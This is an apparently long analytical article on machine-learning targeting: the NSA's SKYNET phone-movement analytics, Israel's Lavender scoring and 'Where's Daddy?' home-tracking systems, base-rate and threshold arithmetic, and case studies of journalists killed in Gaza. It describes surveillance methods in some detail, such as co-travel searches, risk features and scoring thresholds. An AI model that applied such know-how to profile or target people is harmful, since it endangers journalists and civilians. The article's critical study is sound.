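The features in the left-hand column below come from the NSA's second presentation. Each has ordinary explanations, which apply to other people as well as reporters.

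| Feature | Why a reporter's phone might show it | Whose phones might also show it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated visits to places of interest | Sources take several meetings to trust a reporter | Aid workers, medics, traders |
| Overnight trips | The host chooses the hour, and the road home is dangerous after dark | Drivers, relatives, mediators |
| Several SIM cards | One network covers the city and another the valley, or the reporter keeps a number just for sources | Traders and drivers who cross borders |
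| Contacts shared with militants | The group's spokesman calls many reporters | Relatives, mediators, medics who treat the wounded |
| Phone often switched off | The host insists, or the reporter wants to protect a source | Anyone with unreliable electricity |

One of the NSA's sample searches was for people who occasionally visit Akora Khattak and also travel between Peshawar and Lahore. Akora Khattak is a small town with a famous seminary where many Taliban leaders studied. A courier might well go there, but so would students, their parents, the seminary's suppliers and journalists writing about the Taliban.

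Shared contacts spread suspicion especially fast. If a militant group's spokesman calls thirty reporters in a week, each reporter is one hop from a known militant, and everyone the reporters call, including their editors and parents, is two hops away. The reporters also share a contact with every fighter the spokesman calls.

A militant who worries about hidden trackers, as bin Laden did, has good reason to make visitors switch off their phones before a meeting. A visitor whose phone goes silent may be trying to hide, but is often just following the militant's precautions. NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), an internal survey of tools for finding people who travel together, mentions that Australia's signals intelligence agency planned to look for phones that are switched off just before two travellers' paths meet. A reporter who switched off a phone on a militant's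 orders would match this pattern.

Reporters usually travel with a driver and a fixer, a local colleague who arranges interviews and translates. For its travel reports, the NSA looked for "sidekicks", pairs of phones that travel to the same city together, and for phones at the same tower as a suspected courier when he arrived. Analysts were then to repeat the procedure with the phones they had found. If the first phone belonged to a reporter, this would extend the search to the driver, the fixer and the people the reporter had come to interview.

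The co-travel survey distinguishes "incidental" companions, who happen to take the same road, from people with a real relationship. But it passes on a warning against excluding people who seem incidental, since the analysts may not know what the relationship is. It suggests that habits such as frequently switching off a phone or swapping handsets could help to decide. If a trader took the same bus as a courier, a flat phone battery could then count against him. The distinction doesn't protect a reporter who rides to the front with a commander to interview him, because the two do have a relationship.

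In one project in the survey, analysts studied satellite phones that travelled between a government's military sites, found other phones with similar patterns, and inferred that those belonged to government forces too. Most of them may have, but a contractor who delivered fuel to the bases would also have travelled between them.

Mediators may be the hardest people to tell from couriers. A mediator who carries proposals between an armed group and a government, or between two feuding commanders, is delivering messages for militants, probably discreetly. Aid workers need permission from whoever controls a district, so they meet commanders and return when the permission lapses. A fighter's relatives have shared contacts with him all their lives. In Kabul in 2021, US forces killed an aid worker after watching his car for hours.

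Even the locations in a movement record may be wrong. Techdirt's *How Tracking Someone’s Movements Can Make Them Look Guilty* describes how the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill tracked her husband, Trevor Timm, with his permission. At lunchtime the trackers appeared to show him at a private club, but he was eating a taco in a food court directly below it. An intelligence analyst usually can't text the person being tracked to check, as Hill could.

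### A small group inside a low average

The false alarm rate is an average over tens of millions of people, most of whom never go near a militant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 of the 55 million phones belong to conflict reporters and fixers, and that the detector flags 5% of them. That is 100 people, flagged at 625 times the average rate of 0.008%. They would account for about one false positive in 44, although the whole group has only one phone in 27,500. If the detector flagged 1% of the group, the rate would still be 125 times the average, and at 20% it would be 2,500 times. Zaidan's case suggests that the real share was above zero, but no public document shows what it was.

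The NSA's test could hardly have detected a high rate of false positives among reporters. A random sample of 100,000 phones would contain three or four belonging to reporters and fixers, so a detector that flagged every reporter in Pakistan would have added only three or four false positives to the count. If the detector flagged 5% of reporters, there would be about a five in six chance that the sample contained no flagged reporter. To find out how often a detector flags reporters, analysts would have to include many of them in the test on purpose.

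A flag is also much weaker evidence when the phone belongs to a reporter. Suppose that one of the 2,000 reporters is a courier. The detector has an even chance of flagging that one and will flag about 100 of the others, so a flagged reporter has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being a courier. For flagged phones in general, assuming 1,000 couriers, the chance is 1 in 10. An analyst who applied the general figure to a reporter would overstate the chance twentyfold.

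Pollanen's paper on US courts has a similar example in which heavier policing causes the difference. A tool checks for ten risk markers, such as past arrests, in two groups of defendants who are equally likely to commit a violent crime. Among those who would not commit one, each marker appears in the files of 15% in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed group, where officers stop and record people more often. The tool wrongly flags 1.1% of these people in the first group and 14.8% in the second, and its precision drops from 64% to 11%. The same arithmetic applies to reporters, who acquire their markers through work instead of policing.

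### More data of the same kind

Collecting more phone records would help to distinguish couriers from people who stay at home, but would help much less to distinguish them from reporters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that overnight trips to a militant area appear in the records of 60% of couriers, 50% of reporters and 1% of everyone else. Such a trip is then 60 times as likely for a courier as for an ordinary person, but only 1.2 times as likely as for a reporter. Five independent markers with these same percentages would together be nearly 780 million times as likely for a courier as for an ordinary person, but only about 2.5 times as likely as for a reporter. The software could therefore identify the phone's owner as unusual with near certainty, but would have almost no basis for telling whether that person was a courier or a reporter.

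The markers are also unlikely to be independent. During a single interview trip, a journalist's phone can travel to the valley, stay there overnight, be near a commander's phone and then go silent. Software that treats these as four separate signs of guilt counts the same trip four times.

Extra data can even add false positives. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which matches an innocent person by chance 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226, because any 15 of the 1,000 attributes will do. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10³⁵. If the system checked 2,000 attributes and kept the same threshold, it would flag around 83,000 people. Raising the threshold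 would reduce that number, but the system would then miss more of the people it is meant to find.

Such a rule wrongly flags people with more exposure disproportionately often. In another of Pollanen's examples, residents of one neighbourhood match each attribute four times as often as residents of another, and the system wrongly flags them 23 times as often. A reporter's exposure to militants is surely more than four times the average. The NSA's co-travel survey also raised the possibility that combining data sources would significantly increase false positives, but only as a question to consider.

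Evidence that differs between reporters and couriers could separate the two groups. A reporter's trip often leads to a published article that mentions the place. Reporters also call newsrooms, government press offices and the militants' rivals, which couriers have little reason to do. Some of these calls would appear in the same call records that raised the suspicion. The content of a conversation or the word of someone who knows the person could also help. If, for example, 90% of flagged reporters and 2% of couriers had published work that matched their journeys, finding such work would cut the odds that its author was a courier by a factor of 45.

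The features listed in the NSA's slides include no such evidence. Just Security raised the concern that armed forces put far more money and analytical effort into identifying targets than into verifying who is a civilian, which would explain the omission. This evidence would protect some civilians less than others. A fixer's name may never appear on an article, a freelancer may have no newsroom to call, and a mediator's work may depend on leaving no public trace.

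Pollanen worries that showing how little the existing data can prove will encourage governments to collect more invasive data, which he opposes. To clear reporters reliably, an agency would need to know who they are, whom they call and when they travel. A military could use that information to avoid killing them, but a government could also use it to find their sources.

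## Score and threshold: Lavender and the tracking of people to their homes

No public document shows what US forces did with SKYNET's ranking of phones. Israeli intelligence officers have said that their army used a similar ranking of people, produced by a system called Lavender, to choose whom to bomb. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported the accounts of six anonymous officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that generates targets. The investigation appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The army denies much of what the officers said.

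### From a likeness to a list

The officers traced Lavender's role to a change of policy. In earlier wars, they said, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to gather evidence of each man's rank, find his house and find out when he was there. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of men, and the army didn't know who most of them were. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

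Lavender was used to find them, drawing on data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In June 2026, the international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on the system, "Automating civilian harm". In an interview for *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), Rehak said the data Israel holds includes phone locations, communications, payments, drone and camera footage, and family ties. Software has to match these records to individual people, and each match can be wrong. If it links a brother's phone to a man's file, the man's score will partly reflect his brother's calls.

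Rehak said that Lavender then uses positive-unlabelled learning, the method behind SKYNET. The known cases it learned from were members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, listed some of the features that could raise a score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address or phone number, or appearing in Hamas's own files. Appearing in those files may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hamas also governed Gaza and its files presumably named many civilians.

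Some of the software that reads intercepted conversations was unreliable too. An internal audit found that it misinterpreted important Arabic slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system couldn't distinguish their conversations from ones about fruit.

Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Abraham's sources said the score expressed how likely a person was to be a militant. Woodcock described it as the probability of membership in "or closeness to" a militant group, which is different because a commander's mother may be close to his group without belonging to it. As with SKYNET's scores, a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of either membership or closeness.

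Someone then has to choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. That number depended on the threshold and definition in use, so it is not a count of Hamas's fighters or of the people Israel killed.

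A lower threshold usually makes the list less accurate as well as longer. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold, and 10% of them are not militants. The army lowers the threshold and adds another 17,000, of whom 30% are not militants. The list now has 37,000 names, and about 19% of the people on it are not militants.

The choice of training examples matters just as much. A source who had worked with the data scientists training Lavender said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, who rescue people from fires and collapsed buildings. Software trained on data from a rescue worker's phone will look for similar phones, which might belong to ambulance drivers, hospital staff or a reporter who calls the rescue services after every air strike. The source objected that this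 put "many people with a civilian communication profile" among the army's potential targets.

### What the 10% error measured

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

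A random sample of several hundred cases is enough for a useful estimate of an error rate. If the sample was 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 7% to 14%. On a list of 37,000, that would be between 2,600 and 5,200 people. But the estimate applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample, and B. said the threshold kept changing.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as an error. Abraham describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but also writes that the other 10% were not members of its military wing at all. These tests can give different results for someone like a Gaza police officer, who worked for the Hamas government but was not in the military wing. A checker could have counted him as affiliated and recorded a success. If one in ten of the cases recorded as correct was someone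 like him, the share of people on the list who were outside the military wing would be 19%, not 10%. One of the intelligence officers called the boundary "vague", and asked whether a man who helps Hamas without pay, or who left it years ago, is an operative.

The checkers also needed independent information to compare with Lavender's results. The army had turned to the software because it knew little about junior operatives, so it presumably had little other information on them. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they would have tended to confirm its results even when those were wrong.

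The 10% is a share of the people Lavender flagged, so its reported precision was 90%. This error rate is not comparable with SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.008%, which is a share of civilians. Converting precision into a false alarm rate requires a guess at the number of real militants. If there were 35,000 in Gaza, and 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were civilians, Lavender would have flagged 3,700 of about 2.27 million civilians, a false alarm rate of roughly 0.16%.

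That is nearly the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's earlier random forest, whose flags would have been right only about 0.5% of the time if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers' phones. The difference in precision comes mainly from the base rate. On these assumptions, about one Gazan in 66 was a militant, while about one Pakistani phone in 55,000 belonged to a courier. With the same error rates and Gaza's base rate, about 81% of the earlier forest's flags would have been right. A precision of 90% therefore doesn't show that Lavender was an unusually good detector.

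The average of 0.16% includes infants and grandmothers, whom the system was unlikely to flag. If all the mistakes fell on a group of 550,000 men, about one civilian man in 140 was on the list. None of the officers gave a miss rate, so the number of militants Lavender failed to find is unknown.

### Who was on the list by mistake

The officers said Lavender mistakenly flagged people who communicated in ways that resembled militants' habits, and also confused one person with another. One source said the list also included some minors, and that operatives were normally over 17 but this "was not a condition".

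The officers said that before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was male. They assumed that the military wings had no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the machine had made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". The table shows which of the reported mistakes this check could have caught.

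| Person flagged by mistake | What the system got wrong | Would checking for a man's voice catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer or civil defence worker | Role | No, if he is a man |
| Militant's relative | Role | Only if the relative is a woman |
| Someone with the same name and nickname as an operative | Identity | No, if he is a man |
| Someone using a phone that an operative once had | Identity | Only if the user is a woman |

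If 100 of 1,000 people are flagged by mistake and 20 of those 100 are women, the check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people. The error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had changed hands. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army would bomb that person at home with his family. This is the reverse of the Takhar error, in which analysts wrongly believed a SIM card had changed owners. Another source said that Palestinians in the war changed phones constantly, lost them, or lent them to friends and wives. Checking the sample could not have detected handovers that happened afterward, so the 10% would not include some of these deaths.

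Under a protocol that accepts a known error rate, officers treat all these people alike. One source explained that officers didn't need to be sure about a particular person as long as "statistically it's fine". But on a list that is 90% accurate, the strength of the evidence can vary greatly from person to person. It is much weaker for a man who scores just above the threshold because he moved house twice than for a man whose name is in a captured list of fighters.

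The Post's sources described more varied checks. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to review recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, a related system for finding targets. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and it cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration, and another source confirmed that at times they had to check only that the target was male. Another person thought it reasonable to halve the work in wartime but complained that "then they sometimes cut all the work". The 20-second check was therefore probably common in some units and periods, but not universal.

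Soldiers could also check identity with facial recognition, a much better method than listening for a man's voice. According to the Post, they obtained live photographs of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the men were still active members, which a photograph cannot show.

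### "Where's Daddy?"

Lavender selected people to attack, and the army used other software to find them. It usually looked for them at home, because its surveillance systems could easily link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. One of the tracking programs, called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his house. The officer could then mark the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

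The officers said that in the first two weeks of the war, the army entered several thousand people into such programs, including members of Hamas's commando force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later it added everyone on Lavender's list. Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One of them recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

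Even if Lavender has identified a man correctly, the alert that he has come home can be wrong. Someone else may be carrying his phone, or it may be in the house next door. Human Rights Watch warns that neither tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own to direct a precision attack. A correct alert can also go out of date. One source said the army understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were in the building.

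If one man in twenty left home each hour (an invented figure), only about 70% would still be there after seven hours. If 10% of the marked men were also not militants, the chance of hitting a militant would be about 63%. Absent targets were evidently not rare. One officer said that the target had been absent "many times" in his experience, and three had witnessed a strike on a family home whose intended target was elsewhere. Officers sometimes checked the location again before a strike, but at other times decided that a sighting within the last few hours was enough.

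The people most likely to die in these strikes were the target's family and neighbours. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive guided ones, and that the unguided bombs generally destroyed the whole house. Two said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again.

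To apply such a limit, the army had to estimate how many people were inside. According to Abraham, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. If half were thought to have left, the program counted five people in a house of ten. The officers said the army didn't watch the houses to check these estimates, and one recalled bombing a building where several families were hiding without the army's knowledge.

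This method can give the correct total for a neighbourhood and still undercount the people in every house the army bombs. Suppose ten houses have ten residents each, and five of the families have left. The program counts five people in each house, and its total of 50 is correct. But the tracking software raises alerts only at the five occupied houses, which contain ten people each. The program would estimate that a strike on one of them would kill four civilians besides the target, which is within a limit of five, but nine would be there. An alert that a man has come home is evidence that his family may have stayed too, and the formula doesn't take this into account.

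The Post described a more direct method, in which software counted the civilians in an area by combining drone footage with data on phones connecting to nearby towers. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, saw no reason to doubt the army's casualty estimates, given how sophisticated the army's intelligence is. RUSI published this commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, nearly nine months into the war. The army may have used different methods at different times. But the officers said that nobody used such surveillance to estimate casualties in the strikes on junior militants. If so, its quality could not have improved those estimates.

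After a strike on a junior target, the officers learned whether the building had been destroyed, but not whom they had killed. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had listened to relatives' phone calls to find out, but the officers said the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. RUSI points out that if users don't feed the results of strikes back into a model, it will keep repeating its mistakes and may get worse as conditions change.

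### The army's denial and the 2023 talk

The army has described Lavender in much more modest terms. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) quotes its statement to the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The army also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It told +972 that its tools only help officers build a case against a suspect, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

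In February 2023, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described such a tool quite differently. He was introduced as "Col. Yoav" at a talk at Tel Aviv University, where he presented a machine-learning system "for finding new terrorists". Abraham obtained footage and slides of the talk. According to the slides, the system rates Palestinians by how similar they are to known Hamas operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said. He said the army had first used the system in its May 2021 operation in Gaza, and that it had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads.

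This talk is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or another with the same underlying technology. If it was another tool, the army's description of Lavender as a database could still be accurate, but its general denial of using AI to predict who is a terrorist would not be. The denial is easier to defend if the army meant that software never makes the final determination. The colonel said much the same: "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". But software that rates strangers by their likeness to known militants is still predicting who is a militant, even if people decide how to act on the rating.

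A database can also hold predictions, so the army's description and the officers' could both be true. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the army was describing how its tools and procedures were supposed to work, while the officers were describing how people used them in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour, and doubts that its lawyers could have reviewed them carefully at that pace. But if the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only two weeks into the war, the pace of those first 100 hours is weak evidence of how it used Lavender.

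In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony uncritically. Cox argued that an army could equally have adopted these tools because it wanted to obey the law and improve its targeting. The tools' design can't settle this disagreement, because an army could use the same ranked list to start a careful investigation or in place of one.

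### How well the testimony holds up

The officers had good reason to remain anonymous because, the Post notes, it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. But their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking what each officer was in a position to know. RUSI cautions that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems, and that targeting procedures seem to have differed between sectors and commanders in Gaza. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them.

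The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But other officers said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the army was tracking everyone on them a few weeks later. The officers may have served in different places or misremembered the dates. This makes it hard to estimate how many strikes relied on Lavender alone.

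The basic description is much better supported. Officers who defended the system described it the same way as those who condemned it. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought checking a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. The Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, also reported a score for each person, weaker checks after October 2023 and, at times, a check only of the person's sex. Woodcock and Rehak explain clearly how such a score can work, but Rehak credits journalists for what is known about the data, so their analysis is not independent confirmation.

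The largest collection of testimony is *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor, write in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years, and that in many cases the target of a strike turned out not to have been there. They had already published some of the testimony in their investigative reports, so the 24 may include some of the six officers from 2024.

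The directors, Abraham and Szor, conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war. One officer told them that in hundreds of cases he could hear sounds of ordinary family life, such as a crying baby or a television, before he cleared the strike. If his account is accurate, no improvement in the software would have saved those families, because he already knew they were there. The directors' conclusion about the whole campaign requires evidence of what commanders intended, but the testimony shows that a wrong score was only one cause of civilian deaths.

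### Whether the tools reduce harm

The army told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported a similar claim by the army about the Gospel. Critics called that system unproven at best.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly suggests buildings and other structures to attack. According to the Post, it combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. Some look for small changes in the ground that may reveal a tunnel or a buried rocket launcher, and can do in 30 minutes what would otherwise take a week. Human Rights Watch says the Gospel's reported targets include suspected militants' family homes and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population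 into pressuring Hamas.

In an earlier commentary, RUSI doubted that any army would let software do as much as the first reports about the Gospel claimed, and thought it more likely that the system found patterns and people created the targets. RUSI later acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. The army's stated aim was a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match would be a useful safeguard only if the analyst worked from different evidence.

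Software that makes each strike more accurate can still increase the number of mistakes if it makes many more strikes possible. It could plausibly reduce harm, since it can detect a civilian whom a tired analyst would overlook and isn't motivated by revenge. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that finding enemy forces faster would make wars shorter and less deadly. But software can also produce targets much faster than analysts can. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. If the analysts were wrong about 20% of their targets and the software about only 5%, the software would make ten mistakes in two days, as many as the analysts would make in a year.

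Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that this speed did more harm than the errors did, because it gave a government that wanted mass destruction enough approved targets. RUSI likewise concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it, though it blames people's choices rather than the software. Both judgements rest largely on the scale of the bombing, which the army's own figures confirm.

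The army's claim about accuracy is harder to test. Testing it would require records of how often strikes killed the wrong people before and after the new tools arrived. If the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, it may not have those records itself.

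## Journalists killed: which deaths movement analysis can explain

Nobody has published a score, a target file or an officer's account that connects a particular journalist's death to an algorithm's output. Israel has killed more journalists than any other government since CPJ began counting in 1992, and its army reportedly used Lavender's scores to choose targets during the Gaza war. Some journalists may well have been killed because of such scores, but the best-documented killings appear to have had other causes, and in most cases there is too little evidence to tell.

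### Three routes to an attack

An army can come to attack a journalist in at least three ways. Software or an analyst may flag the journalist for moving like a militant or sharing a militant's contacts, as the NSA's detector did with Ahmad Zaidan. Officials may accuse the journalist of belonging to an armed group on other grounds, such as a captured document or an informant's word. Or soldiers who know nothing about the journalist may take a camera, a drone or a person on a rooftop for a threat.

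| Route | When the mistake happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for movements or contacts | Before the strike, perhaps by weeks | A score or target file that predates the strike and rests on phone data, or an officer's account of that strike |
| Accused of membership on other grounds | Before the strike, or afterwards as a justification | Documents or statements naming the journalist, and proof that the people who ordered the strike relied on them |
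| Misread on the spot | In the last minutes | Recordings of the crew's conversation, video of what they saw, and the position of the nearest troops |

The routes can combine, as when a reporter's contacts put him on a list and a drone crew that knows he is on it then mistakes his tripod for a weapon. Many journalists also die when nobody is aiming at them, because they live next door to a target or are standing near one.

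Israel would hold most of the evidence in the right-hand column. CPJ has asked Israel for more information about every journalist CPJ has recorded as killed by Israeli forces. Sara Qudah of CPJ told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Israel had not credibly investigated any of these deaths since the war began.

### CPJ's count

As of 24 September 2026, CPJ had recorded 247 journalists and media workers killed in the Gaza war and related conflicts, including the war with Iran that began in February 2026. It attributes 241 of the deaths to Israel.

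| Killed by Israel | Number |
|---|---|
| Palestinians in Gaza | 189 |
| Palestinians in Israeli detention | 2 |
| Lebanese in Lebanon | 16 |
| Iranians in Iran | 3 |
| Yemenis in Yemen | 31 |

Of the other six, Hamas killed four Israelis, an armed group in Gaza killed a Palestinian, and US-Israeli strikes killed an Iranian.

CPJ lists a death if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person may have died in relation to their work, including in crossfire. It reserves the word "murder" for the targeted killing of a journalist, planned or spontaneous, in direct relation to the journalist's work. It has confirmed 74 murders in these conflicts. To judge by the names, they include all 31 Yemenis and several Lebanese, which leaves roughly 33 in Gaza. CPJ thinks the true number may be far higher, because much of the evidence in Gaza no longer exists. It also cautions that deaths it does not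 classify as murder may still have been unlawful.

A journalist whom software mistook for a militant doesn't fit CPJ's categories well. CPJ's guide to its data explains murder as killing in retaliation for a journalist's reporting. The army would have killed this journalist on purpose, but not for his reporting. If CPJ didn't know why the army had attacked, it might class the death as murder or as crossfire. Neither the murder count nor the crossfire count can therefore be used to estimate how many journalists died because software wrongly flagged them.

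Some of the people on CPJ's earlier lists were fighters. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad published obituaries that identified them, which prompted the review described in The Straits Times' *Journalist group drops 22 from Gaza war dead after listed as combatants* (2026). CPJ says it removed 19 people because they had engaged in combat and three because they were not journalists or media workers. It had already removed eight others for engaging in combat. Software that flagged any of the 27 people removed for engaging in combat as militants would have been right.

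CPJ now excludes active members of an armed group's military wing, including those in its media units. Affiliation alone does not exclude someone who was working as a civilian journalist, as The Jerusalem Post's *CPJ takes 20 Gaza journalists off war casualties list* explains. Critics think the list still includes many militants. Kredo (2026), in *Committee to Protect Journalists Still Has Dozens of Violent Militants*, reported an audit that linked at least 120 of 209 names to Hamas and other factions. The article appeared in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, a month before CPJ announced its results. The headline refers only to "dozens" of violent militants, and a link to a faction can be much weaker than belonging to its military wing.

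### Hamza Dahdouh and Mustafa Thuraya

On 7 January 2024 an Israeli missile hit a car in southern Gaza, killing Hamza Dahdouh of Al Jazeera, freelance drone operator Mustafa Thuraya and their driver. The memory card from Thuraya's drone survived. Loveluck, Piper and colleagues used it to reconstruct the morning in the Washington Post article *Drone footage raises questions about Israeli justification for deadly strike on Gaza*.

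The journalists had gone to film a house that an Israeli strike had destroyed. Thuraya was flying his consumer drone by 10:39 and stopped recording at 10:55. Another strike hit the site at 11:01, and the group drove away behind an ambulance. The missile hit their car at about 11:10.

The army's explanation changed over the next three days. It first said it had struck "a terrorist who operated an aircraft that posed a threat to IDF troops". Its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, then told NBC that each journalist's death was unfortunate and that the drone had made the men look like terrorists. On 10 January the army said military intelligence had confirmed that Thuraya belonged to Hamas and Dahdouh to Islamic Jihad. It also said the drone had posed an "immediate threat".

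Hagari's remark describes a misreading made in the moment, and the physical evidence fits that account. Thuraya's 38 clips show rescuers, children and other reporters, but no Israeli soldiers or equipment. Two analysts who checked satellite images for the Post found no military deployments within about two kilometres. In *Shot From Above* (2025), Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images and data, put the nearest possible Israeli activity more than five kilometres away.

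The crew of the Israeli aircraft could not see Thuraya's footage, and Hamas does use drones against Israeli troops, so it was reasonable to suspect an unknown drone. It is much harder to see what immediate threat remained 15 minutes after he stopped filming, when he was in a car following an ambulance.

The evidence that Dahdouh and Thuraya belonged to armed groups is mixed. The army released a document dated June 2022, with the logo of Islamic Jihad's military wing, that lists Dahdouh's name beside a payment of $224. Michael Milshtein, a former head of the Palestinian department in Israeli military intelligence, said the document followed the group's basic format. Erik Skare, a historian of the group, thought it could be authentic but found its wording and mix of English and Arabic unusual. The army said another document named Thuraya as a deputy squad commander, but did not publish it.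 Thuraya had worked for about five years as a photographer for the religious affairs ministry in Gaza's Hamas-led government, which is not evidence that he was a fighter.

Al Jazeera and the men's families rejected the accusations. Dahdouh's father and an official briefed on the case said Dahdouh had permission to leave Gaza, which Israel would be unlikely to give a known militant. CPJ classifies his death as murder and calls Israel's claim about him unsubstantiated.

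The army would not tell the Post when it had found the documents or whether it had used them to plan the strike. If it found them afterwards, they cannot explain why the crew fired, whatever they prove about the two men. An Israeli video shows a military drone locking on to the car minutes after it left the site. The army could have followed the car by camera from there, without using a phone signal or a score. Thuraya's old job might have raised his rating in a system like Lavender, but there is no evidence that anyone consulted one.

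### Cameras, drones and vantage points

Other journalists have died or lost limbs after flying camera drones in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *How operating drones became a death sentence for Gaza's journalists* counts at least five by early 2025. The article was part of the Gaza Project, an investigation by several news organisations under Forbidden Stories, a nonprofit that continues the work of killed journalists.

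Abdallah al-Hajj had filmed the ruins of al-Shati refugee camp for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. On 24 February 2024 he flew his drone there for about five minutes and put it away. He was asking fishermen the price of their fish when he lost both legs in a strike that killed two other people, one of them his 18-year-old nephew. The Israeli army said it had killed a "terrorist cell using a drone" that posed an imminent threat to forces in the area. Bellingcat found signs of Israeli troops about 3.5 kilometres to the south during that month, but could not tell whether they were still there that day. Al-Hajj says the accusation is false and points out that Israeli soldiers checked him twice afterwards and let him leave Gaza for treatment.

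Michael Ofer-Ziv, an Israeli reservist, described an attitude that would explain such strikes. He spent the first two months of the war in a military control room, checking that the army was not firing on its own soldiers. He said he never received written rules of engagement, and that the understanding was to shoot any non-Israeli drone and the person flying it, "no questions asked". He said "we didn't talk about" whether this applied to journalists. His service ended before the strikes on Thuraya and al-Hajj, so his account describes general practice, not those decisions.

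Maurice Hirsch, who spent 19 years in the army's legal corps, said it wouldn't be unreasonable to assume that someone flying a drone close to fighting forces belonged to the enemy. That is fair on a battlefield, but it does less to justify attacks on people who had finished filming and were several kilometres from the nearest known troops.

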